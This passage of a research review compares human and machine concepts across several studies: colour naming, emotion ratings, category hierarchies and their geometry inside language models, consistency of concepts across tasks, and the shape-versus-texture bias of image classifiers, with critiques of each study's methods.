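Research on colour names suggests the opposite. Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, cite converging evidence that human systems of categories are close to the best possible compression. That research uses the *information bottleneck*, which balances the complexity of a set of categories against how accurately they preserve relevant information. That information comes from outside the clusters, so people don't score worse simply because their categories differ from a model's.

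Imel and Zaslavsky had language models learn invented colour-naming systems and pass them on repeatedly. The systems began as random and became more efficient, as they do when people perform the task. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of efficient systems found in human languages, while other models settled on simple ones. This gives some support to the idea that models favour simpler categories, although the simpler systems were not necessarily more efficient.

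### More uniform concepts of emotion

*Too Categorical to be Human* provides better evidence that models' concepts can be more uniform than people's, because people and models rated the same scenarios and the researchers didn't need to borrow an embedding. The researchers used a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the ratings. Its macro-F1, which averages performance across the emotions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.26 with human ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings.

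The prompts named the emotion, which could have led models to give a stock answer. When the researchers removed the name, the models' ratings varied more within each emotion, but still less than people's. Without the name, the models misidentified the emotion 47% of the time, but the difference remained when the researchers kept only the scenarios the models had identified correctly.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant doesn't seem to cause these differences. After the first stage of training, when OLMo 3 had only learned to predict text, its ratings within each emotion were already more uniform than people's. Different emotions moved further apart mainly during a middle stage with many reasoning examples, and later training changed little.

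The human ratings combine answers from 72 people, who each rated 30 scenarios, whereas each model rated all 270. The consistent differences between raters described earlier therefore add to the human spread within an emotion. The researchers report that their results hold when they control for sampling noise, but they didn't compare a model with one person who had rated every scenario. That person's ratings might be much more uniform than the group's.

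## Concept hierarchies, from broad categories to specific kinds

A beagle is also a dog and an animal, and people could call it any of the three. Psychologists call "animal" the *superordinate* level, "dog" the *basic* level and "beagle" the *subordinate* level. In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that the basic level has a special role. People shown a picture of a dog, for example, usually say "dog" instead of "animal" or the name of the breed.

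*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) summarises further evidence from Rosch and others. People apply basic-level names to pictures faster than other names. Giving people a category's name just before a picture can help them identify the picture, and the basic level is the most general level at which this works. Young children can sort things into basic-level categories before they can sort them into other categories.

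The usual explanation is that basic-level categories are both informative and easy to tell apart. Knowing that something is a dog reveals much more about it than knowing it is an animal. Knowing it is a beagle adds less, and beagles are harder to tell from other hounds than dogs are from cats. Experts, however, get the most information from a more specific level, so a dog breeder might well say "beagle".

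### Why broad distinctions can come first

Infants seem to grasp broad distinctions before fine ones, even though people may name things at the basic level first. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show why a neural network would also learn broad distinctions first. Their network learns to predict the properties of each item it is given. It has two layers of adjustable weights and only multiplies and adds, which makes it a *deep linear network*. A single layer could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently.

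A slightly extended version of their example has four items and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique called *singular value decomposition* rewrites such a table as a sum of simpler patterns, or *modes*:

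$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^{\top}$$

Each mode combines a pattern across the items, $v^\alpha$, with a pattern across the properties, $u^\alpha$. The number $s_\alpha$ is the mode's strength, or how much of the table it accounts for. In the mode that separates animals from plants, for instance, $v$ is (½, ½, −½, −½), and $u$ is positive for moving and negative for having roots. (Saxe and colleagues also use an item's position in $v$ as a measure of its typicality.)

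The network starts with tiny random weights, so every mode begins with a strength close to zero. If $a$ is a mode's current strength in the network, it grows according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall speed of learning. The factor $s-a$ is the error that remains. The factor $a$ appears because the two layers multiply each other, so neither can do much for a mode that the other barely carries. Growth is therefore slow at first and then sudden, and a stronger mode takes off sooner. With a single layer the equation is just $\tau\, db/dt = s-b$, and every mode closes the same fraction of its gap in the same time.

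From a starting strength of $\varepsilon$, a mode comes within $\varepsilon$ of its full strength after roughly $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\varepsilon)$ in the deep network and $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$ in the single-layer one. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the example gives these times, in units of $\tau$:

| Mode | Strength | Time, two layers | Time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
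| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak versus rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The deep network separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon, even though nobody gave it a hierarchy. The broad distinction is stronger because more of the table depends on it. Saxe and colleagues found the same order in artificial data where items inherit their properties down a family tree, with occasional mutations.

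This order of learning can produce mistakes that nothing in the data supports, much as children sometimes claim that worms have bones. In the example, the prediction that a salmon can fly is a sum of contributions from the modes. The mode shared by all four items contributes 0.25, the animal–plant mode adds 0.25, and the canary–salmon mode subtracts 0.5. If the network finished learning each mode before starting the next, its prediction would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and then drop to the correct value of zero. A single-layer network never makes these temporary mistakes.

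Strength can also determine whether a network learns a category at all. For separate categories hidden among irrelevant items and properties, Saxe and colleagues derive a measure of *coherence*:

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

Here $K_o$ and $K_f$ are the numbers of items and properties in the category, and $N_o$ and $N_f$ are the totals. A member has each of the category's properties with probability $p$, and other combinations of item and property occur with probability $q$. The network learns nothing about the category unless $C$ is above 1. If the first fraction equals 1, 40 items sharing 40 properties are enough to stand out among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, since $C$ is about 1.26.

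The theory explains the basic-level advantage less well. Saxe and colleagues point out that this advantage usually appears in naming tasks with older participants, so it needn't conflict with what infants learn first. How often people hear each name may also contribute to it. But when researchers teach people invented categories and control for frequency, people still often learn the basic level first.

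Their explanation is that basic-level distinctions can become the strongest modes if basic-level categories are very unlike one another. In the four-item example, the squared strength of the animal–plant mode exceeds that of the canary–salmon mode by $2(b-c)$, where $b$ is the number of properties that two animals or two plants share and $c$ is the number that an animal and a plant share. The finer distinction is therefore stronger only if a canary shares fewer properties with a salmon than with an oak. Researchers can invent categories with this pattern, but it seems unlikely to describe real birds and fish.

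### Categories as directions in a language model

Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models encode hierarchies in a specific geometric form. They studied *unembedding vectors*. A model has one of these vectors for each word or piece of a word it can produce, and the dot product of that vector with the model's current internal activity is the word's score as a possible next word.

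In their account, which Nava and Wyart (2026) describe in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, a category such as "bird" also has a vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity should make the model more likely to produce words for birds, without affecting unrelated matters such as which language it is writing in. The vector should also work as a detector. Anything that is an animal should have the same dot product with the animal vector, whether it is a bird or an animal in general:

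$$\ell_{\text{bird}}\cdot\ell_{\text{animal}} = \ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot\ell_{\text{animal}}, \quad\text{so}\quad (\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})\cdot\ell_{\text{animal}} = 0$$

A dot product of zero means that two vectors are at a right angle, or *orthogonal*. What distinguishes birds from animals in general is therefore orthogonal to the animal direction, so changing a bird into a fish doesn't make it any less of an animal.

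The theory predicts that sibling categories such as bird, fish and mammal form a *simplex*, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. In a simplex, no corner is a mixture of the others. If the fish vector lay halfway between the bird and mammal vectors, anything that raised the scores of birds and mammals would also raise the score of fish, so the model couldn't adjust the three separately. But finding a simplex is weak evidence for the theory, because a few random points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form one.

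Orthogonality is easier to test. Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that links nouns to more general and more specific ones. For each category $w$ and its parent $p$, they computed

$$\cos(\ell_w-\ell_p,\ \ell_p)$$

which should be close to zero. When Nava and Wyart repeated the test on the language model Gemma 2B, the values did cluster near zero, and they moved well away from it when the parents were shuffled.

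However, parent and child vectors come from overlapping sets of words, which could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose the vectors for "canary", "robin", "salmon" and "trout" are equally long and at right angles to each other, so they contain no information about which words are related. If a category's vector is the average of its words, "bird" is (½, ½, 0, 0) and "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Their difference is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is orthogonal to "animal". If "animal" were replaced with an unrelated parent made from four other such words, the cosine between the difference and the parent would be −0.58.

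The actual calculation is more complex than an average. It also uses a separate random 70% of the words for each category, which reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. Comparing the results with those for nested groups of randomly chosen words would show how much of the effect comes from the overlap.

Nava and Wyart offer another explanation, which is that the geometry comes from how often words occur together. They found that nouns close to each other in WordNet appear together more often than their separate frequencies predict. This excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between the nouns:

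$$f(d) = 1.97\,e^{-1.24d}$$

The value is about 0.57 for "tree" and "plant", which are one link apart, 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree". The resulting table has modes much like those of Saxe and colleagues' table of properties. In a small tree of organisms, the mode that separates animals from plants has a strength of about 2.7, and the modes that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees have strengths of about 1.8.

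The researchers then sampled many sets of 15 nouns that form a tree in WordNet. Word2vec embeddings and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the predicted modes better than they did after shuffling. Embeddings computed from the fitted curve alone also nearly passed the orthogonality test. The geometry therefore doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that usefulness doesn't drive this organisation. Their results show that word co-occurrence is *enough* to produce the pattern, which leaves open whether something else contributes to it in a language model. The theory was built for simple word embeddings, and the tests left out ambiguous words, which a language model has to interpret from context.

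### Finding a category and changing the answer

Even a clear geometric pattern may have no effect on what a model does. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could find a concept's parent in a model's internal activity and whether they could change it. They also included multi-word names, which Park and colleagues' method can't handle, and examined the model's middle layers.

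Their hierarchies included places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each kind of link, such as from a city to its country, they fitted a linear map from the model's activity for the child to its activity for the parent. Running the map backwards gave a direction for each parent. They identified the parent of "Osaka" as the one whose direction had the largest dot product with the model's activity for "Osaka". They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

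To test whether a direction affects the model's answer, they gave it a prompt such as "Paris is part of". They subtracted the direction for France from the activity for "Paris", added the one for Germany, and counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". These are the results for two of the domains:

| Model | Organisms: parent identified | Organisms: edit worked | People: parent identified | People: edit worked |
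|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 88% | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% | 92% | 46% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% | 85% | 25% |

The test included only links that all four models had got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so the figures measure how the models encode their knowledge rather than how much they have. In Qwen3 14B, the directions usually identified an organism's parent category but rarely changed the model's answer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may store the information it uses in a form that a linear map can't capture.

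The same gap appeared when they applied maps fitted to one domain to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, these maps often still identified the right parent, but edits based on them worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The directions were still arranged similarly overall across domains. On a measure of how much two sets of points differ in shape, the hierarchies differed from one another by 1.88 on average, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text.

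A successful edit doesn't show that the model reasons with the hierarchy. After an edit, Llama 3.1 8B placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but a person who believed that Silvassa was in Japan would also move it from Southern to Eastern Asia. A stronger test would check whether the edited model makes such further changes. Even without an edit, the levels aren't always consistent. The directions for the same model correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but placed the cetaceans among the fish.

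### The level models use when naming things

Hierarchies also affect the words that models choose. Sawyer and colleagues asked two models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D, to describe the main subject of each of 28,250 photographs in as few words as possible. The photographs came from 565 EcoSet categories, which the researchers treated as basic-level. Llama used the category's name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%.

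The paper treats any rate above 50% as a sign of a human-like preference for the basic level, but the rates are hard to interpret without human answers to the same photographs. Answers not counted as basic-level aren't necessarily more general or more specific, since the model may have used a synonym, described something else in the picture or failed to recognise the object. An answer such as "polar bear" would presumably count as basic-level because it contains "bear", even though it is more specific. Sorting the answers by level would give a clearer result.

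The researchers also looked for two subtler effects found in human studies. Rosch found that people tend to be more specific about non-living things, and both models used the basic-level name slightly less often for these. To imitate expertise, the researchers told the models to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one and then describe the picture. The rate of basic-level names fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo, consistent with human experts' use of more specific names. But answers were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and stating the profession used some of them, so part of the fall may come from descriptions that were cut short.

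### Do a model's mistakes follow the hierarchy?

Mistaking an oak for a maple is a smaller error than mistaking it for a motorcycle. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) use this idea to compare a model's confusions with a human hierarchy. They add up the probabilities that a classifier gives to the classes within each broader category. If the model gives 60% to oak, 20% to maple and 20% to pine, the total for "tree" is 100%, so the model's uncertainty is only about which kind of tree the picture shows.

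They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when all the probability is on one option:

$$H = -\sum_i v_i \log_2 v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the probability of option *i*. For the three trees, entropy falls from 1.37 bits at the level of species to zero at the level of trees. If the model had split its probability in the same proportions between an elephant, a mushroom and a motorcycle, moving up a level wouldn't reduce the entropy at all. The average reduction over many pictures shows how well the human hierarchy accounts for the model's uncertainty.

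Boggust and colleagues applied this to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broader groups. In nearly half of its decisions, the classifier was confident of a single class or, failing that, of a broader group. This was true of only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. Most of its errors were therefore worse than confusing two similar species, which fits Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that ViT-L barely beat guessing on triplets from three different classes.

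The hierarchy worked better for some groups than for others. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty. Moving up from particular animals to "medium mammals" removed much less.

Some of the mistakes may come from the hierarchy itself. Every group in CIFAR-100 has exactly five classes, so vehicles are split into two arbitrary groups. The hierarchy also separates sharks from whales and dolphins, which is biologically correct but hard to see in a picture 32 pixels wide. A person looking at the same pictures might make some of the same mistakes, so human guesses would be a fairer standard than the official groups.

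The researchers used the method to measure how specific older language models' answers were. A typical sentence was about where the Lake Louise Ski Resort is, with "Alberta" as the specific answer and "Canada" as the general one. BERT-large preferred the specific answer in 42% of the sentences about locations. When the researchers compared all the related words in WordNet at or below the specific answer with all those above it, the figure rose to 97%. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the method compares the highest-scoring word on each side, and the side with more words has more chances to include a high-scoring one.

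### Category knowledge and free association

In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) had models produce category relations themselves, whereas the studies above gave models a hierarchy or a picture to name. They prompted Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with about 12,000 words and collected free associations, definitions and category relations, which included broader terms, narrower terms, synonyms and antonyms. They then built a network of linked words from each kind of answer. "Doctor" might be linked to "sick" and "hospital" in the association network, and to "medical professional" and "cardiologist" in the category network.

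Abramski and colleagues then tested whether they could merge any of the three networks without losing much information about the structure. They could merge the association and category networks for both models, but had to keep all three networks separate for the human data. They conclude that the models represent categorical knowledge only weakly and often replace it with association. When asked for the antonym of "chair", which has none, the models tended to offer something like "table".

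The human networks come from different sources, however, which weakens the comparison. Thousands of people supplied the free associations, but the definitions and category relations came from WordNet, whose compilers had time to check their entries and could leave an antonym blank. Ordinary people asked to list broader terms and antonyms for thousands of words might also have given some associations instead. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same prompts as the models.

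Sakata and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1 8B. For relations that the model had answered correctly in a quiz, they could usually identify the right parent concept from its internal activity. The two results are compatible, because a model can recognise that a dolphin is a mammal and still give loose associations when it has to produce relations on its own. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap between how models rated properties and which properties they listed freely.

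## Whether a language model has one conceptual structure across tasks

Suppose a language model treats hammers and saws as very similar when it rates pairs of words, but not when it compares three words at a time. Neither result is a better candidate for the model's concept of a hammer.

People's judgments also shift with context, as Tversky argued, so some variation between tasks is normal. A model differs from people in this respect only if its similarities vary more than theirs, or vary in different ways.

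### Three ways to measure thirty concepts

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) measured the similarity among 30 concepts in three ways. Half were tools and half were reptiles or amphibians.

The first measure came from an older Belgian study in Dutch. Participants listed properties of each concept, and four raters then judged whether each property was true of each concept. Two concepts counted as similar if they shared many properties. For the second measure, 18 American online workers saw a target word and chose which of two other words was closer to it in meaning. For the third, ten workers rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

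GPT-3 did all three tasks. After it listed properties, the researchers asked it whether each of the 580 properties was true of each concept. The lists alone gave 786 links between concepts and properties, and the yes-or-no answers raised the number to 7,845.

Suresh and colleagues compared the resulting structures with a Procrustes score, on which 1 is a perfect match:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
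|---|---|---|
| Properties and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Properties and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

People's structures agreed well even though the tasks involved two languages and two populations. GPT-3's agreed less in every comparison.

Much of GPT-3's inconsistency across tasks came from its pairwise ratings. Its property-based structure accounted for 78% to 89% of the variation in the three human structures, and its triplet-based structure for 69% to 82%, but its ratings accounted for only 14% to 51%. Noise may explain part of the gap, because the human ratings were averages over ten people, while GPT-3 seems to have rated each pair once. A model may also use a seven-point scale badly even if its concepts are coherent. Another model in the study, FLAN-UL2, had trouble even with the triplets, answering "Dangerous" when asked whether a caiman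 or a crocodile was more similar to a shovel.

Properties and triplets make a fairer comparison, because GPT-3 did reasonably well on both. Its two structures matched each other at 0.72, still well below the human 0.96. They matched the human property-based structure at 0.89 and 0.82. If they had nothing else in common and their errors were unrelated, they would match each other at roughly 0.89 × 0.82 = 0.73, which is close to the actual score. This rule is only approximate for Procrustes scores, but it suggests that GPT-3's answers were more like two separate approximations of the human structure than the product of a stable structure of its own that differed from people's.

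The human scores are less impressive than they seem, because the concepts fall into two very different groups, tools and reptiles. If the difference between these groups accounted for 90% of the variation in each structure, two tasks whose structures matched in no other way would still score about 0.81. A set of 30 tools would be a harder test for both people and models.

Suresh and colleagues attribute the difference to how people and models handle context. On one theory of human memory, many kinds of behaviour draw on a common core of knowledge that the current task affects relatively little. A language model computes its representation of a word from the surrounding text, so a new instruction can change the representation itself. When the researchers had some models reason step by step before answering, the models' structures became closer to people's. However, only some of the models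 became more consistent across tasks, and none came close to people's consistency.

### How much of the gap comes from the measurement

People's conceptual structures can also look incoherent if researchers measure them badly. When people list properties, they leave out most of what they know. They might list a long neck for a giraffe or a swan but not for a beer bottle, though most will agree when asked that a beer bottle has one.

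Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, measured how much this matters. Fifty people listed properties of 786 concepts, and the researchers kept about 8,200 of the properties. Checking every property against every concept would have taken more than six million judgments, so they used language models. Flan-T5 XXL judged each pair, and GPT-4o checked the pairs that Flan-T5 had labeled true. The average number of properties per concept rose from about 20 to about 700, and the share of properties that belonged to only one concept fell from 78% to 5%.

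The researchers built 1,424 triplets on which the two sets of properties led to different answers. In the original lists, for example, "accordion" was closer to "geyser" than to "flute". The majority of 31 students agreed with the model-checked properties on 86.2% of the triplets and with the original lists on the other 13.8%. Ordinary word embeddings matched the students on 60.4%.

The 86.2% figure doesn't measure how well the properties would predict people's choices in general, because the researchers picked the triplets on which the two sets disagreed most. The result also doesn't show that models know people's concepts better than people do, because nobody had checked the original lists, and human raters with enough time might have improved them just as much.

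Some of the 700 properties are probably wrong. The researchers chose their method by testing it on 6,122 combinations on which all the human raters agreed, which are the easy cases. If the models wrongly accepted even 2% of the false combinations, each concept would gain about 150 false properties. The properties evidently predicted the students' choices despite such errors.

Newer language models' answers can match their internal representations more closely on one task than on another. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (*From Associations to Activations*, 2026) gave eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters two tasks on the same 5,000 nouns. In one, the model saw a word and picked the two most related words from a list of 16. In the other, it gave five free associations for each word. The researchers used each set of answers to calculate how similar the nouns were, then compared the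 results with the similarities between the model's internal representations of the words. The average correlation was 0.43 for the forced choices and 0.18 for the free associations.

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to how sparse the free associations are. Suppose a model answers "lemon" with "sour", "yellow" and "juice", and "lime" with "green", "tart" and "tequila". The two words share no answers, so their similarity is zero, though the same model might pick "lime" for "lemon" out of any 16 words. The forced-choice task avoids this problem because it compares each word with all 4,999 others. Sparse answers could therefore make a model look inconsistent even if both tasks drew on the same knowledge. Sparseness may not fully explain the difference, which was larger for abstract words, such as those for feelings, than for plants, animals and food.

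This is the closest thing to a retest of the 2023 result, but it isn't a replication because it includes no human answers. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* compares 77 language models and does include human answers, but it estimates each model's structure from triplets alone. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the three-task comparison with people on newer models. The claim that language models lack a coherent conceptual structure therefore rests mainly on results from GPT-3 and two FLAN models.

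### A stable structure within one task

The best evidence for a stable structure comes from a reverse-dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and produces the word for it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models this task in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, starting each prompt with examples of other descriptions paired with their words. They recorded the model's internal activity near the end of its processing, just before it produced the answer, and treated this as its representation of the concept.

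The researchers' main model, LLaMA3-70B, named 79.5% of the THINGS concepts correctly after one example and 89.5% after 24. It did more than copy from the prompt. When the only example paired the description being tested with a wrong answer, such as a random string of letters, the model repeated that answer. But as the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

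Xu and colleagues tested whether the similarities between concepts depended on the examples by changing the examples and correlating the resulting tables of similarities. The table from 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with the table from one example and at 0.97 with the table from 24. The researchers call this a context-independent structure.

They then tested the representations against human data and compared them with FastText, a set of word embeddings:

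| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings of word pairs | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Concepts placed in the right one of 23 categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

For the category test, the researchers averaged the representations in each category, leaving out the concept they were testing, and assigned that concept to the nearest average. Comparing the concept with individual category members worked about as well. The model's odd-one-out score was far below the human ceiling of 67.7%, and the model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. This is to be expected, since people saw photographs and the model only read descriptions.

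The last test used ratings of properties, such as the speed or size of animals. The researchers gave the model the two extremes as examples, such as a whale and an ant for size, and asked it to rate the other animals. They used the difference between the representations of the extremes as a scale and located each animal on it. Across 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The weakest result was for the age of clothing.

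These results don't conflict with those of Suresh and colleagues, who changed the task, because Xu and colleagues changed the examples but kept the task the same. The property ratings did involve a different task, but Xu and colleagues derived new representations for it from new prompts. That test shows that the model can rearrange its concepts to suit a question, not that one fixed arrangement produced all the results.

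The studies also measured different things, internal activity in one and answers in the other. A model could have a stable arrangement of concepts when it identifies things from descriptions but make little use of it when it rates pairs. Xu and colleagues caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

A follow-up study, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows that models do use such a structure in the reverse-dictionary task. The researchers looked for a part of the internal activity that stays similar from the middle layers onward. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a description corrupted so that the model no longer favoured the right word, then restored only this part of its activity at a single layer. At the best layer, this recovered 98% of the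 lost performance, measured by the log-probability of the right word. With an intact prompt, removing the same part made the right word less likely but didn't destroy performance, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer.

They also took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to suit another set, and added it to the model's activity there. This shifted the model's answer from one concept to the other almost as well as a difference from the same set did. The effects were similar in four other tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and clearer in larger models. But they transferred concepts between sets of examples, not between tasks. Moving a difference from the reverse-dictionary task into a similarity-rating task would test directly whether both use the same structure.

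### Changing the basis of similarity on request

People can compare the same objects by size or by kind, so a model with human-like concepts should be able to switch between the two when asked.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested this with 46 roughly spherical objects, of which 25 were manufactured and 21 were fruits or vegetables. Both groups covered a similar range of sizes, so size and kind were almost unrelated. People and three models chose which of two objects was more similar to a third, either in size or in kind. The models also answered a neutral version that mentioned neither. The researchers derived a two-dimensional map from each set of choices and compared the maps. The scores below are Procrustes correlations, which are not squared and so look higher than the scores for GPT-3:

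| Model | Match with human kind map, neutral question | Match with human kind map, asked about kind | Match with human size map, neutral question | Match with human size map, asked about size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Without further instructions, all three models favoured kind. A few examples in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggest a similar preference. In these, people sometimes matched "cat" with "meow", while models more often matched it with "rat". When asked about size, only the largest model moved clearly closer to people's size map, and Qwen moved further away.

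The researchers also tried to steer the models by changing their internal activity instead of the question. One method took the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of examples and added it to the model's activity during the task. Another strengthened features found by a sparse autoencoder. These methods produced fewer correct answers than a plain instruction, and none clearly improved the match with people's size map. So finding a direction for size inside a model is not enough to make the model compare objects by size as people do.

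The models may match people poorly on size because they don't know the sizes well enough, or because they follow the instruction more strictly than people do. When the choice is close, people comparing sizes may still be influenced by kind, and treat an orange as closer to an apple than to a baseball. A model that ignored kind would give more correct answers but match people less well. Comparing the models with people only on triplets where the sizes differ greatly would help to separate these explanations.

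## Shape and texture in visual categorization

A cat can normally be recognized by either its outline or its fur, so a correct label on an ordinary photograph doesn't reveal which of them a person or a network used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) separated the two with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, an older design that includes VGG-16 and ResNet-50.) People still see a cat in this picture, but ResNet-50 gave its highest probability, 64%, to "Indian elephant".

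### The cue-conflict experiment

The researchers made these pictures with *style transfer*, which combines the layout of one photograph with the texture of another. A program records how strongly the features of a network respond at each position in the first photograph. From the second photograph, it keeps only how much each pair of features responds together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$$

where $F_{ip}$ is the response of feature *i* at position *p*. Because the sum runs over all positions, it captures what elephant skin looks like up close but not where anything is. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it roughly matches both the first photograph's layout and the second one's sums.

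Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, all of which the four networks in the study classified correctly. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. For a manufactured object, the "texture" was often many such objects together, for example bottles side by side. The researchers made five pictures for each combination of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

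Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The *shape bias* is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The formula discards every trial on which the answer matches neither. People had a shape bias of 0.96, compared with 0.43 for AlexNet, 0.31 for GoogLeNet, 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.17 for VGG-16. Another group of people, whose instructions were to ignore the shape and name the texture, still leaned substantially toward the shape.

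Geirhos and colleagues attributed the networks' texture bias to their training data. A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel windows has the right ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70% of the time, so a network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet in which each image was redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. Its shape bias rose from 0.22 to 0.81.

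### How discarded trials hide poor recognition

Suppose that three networks each classify the same ten pictures, with these invented results:

| Network | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Answers matching neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |

A and B get the same score, though A recognises something in nine pictures and B in only three. C fails on nine pictures and still scores higher than the average person. A network can also raise its score without getting better at recognising shape. For example, A's shape bias would rise to 1.00 if its three texture answers were replaced by answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

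The shape-bias score can exclude many trials, because it counts only answers that match a picture's shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, report that when CNNs trained on ImageNet could choose only from a restricted list of categories, they matched the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. The score then excludes half of the trials. When all of ImageNet's classes counted as possible answers, the figures fell to 4% and 21%, so the score would exclude three quarters. The choice of list also changes the shape bias, which, calculated from these averages, is 0.40 with the restricted list and 0.16 with all the classes.

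Larger and newer models score much higher on shape bias than the four networks of 2018. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 0.60 for a large open version of CLIP, 0.87 for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and 0.99 for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier. But blurring the test pictures was enough to raise the CLIP model's score to 0.96, so a human-level shape bias is weak evidence that a model sees shapes as people do.

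### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the images as well as the score. The transferred textures still contain colours and parts of outlines. They also cover the background, so the texture category takes up more of the image than the shape category. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

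Good evidence supports the objection about the background. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background and measured the shape bias of 86 models again. The bias rose about as much as it does when researchers train a network on repainted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in a control experiment. When they filled plain silhouettes with texture, the networks showed a weaker texture bias.

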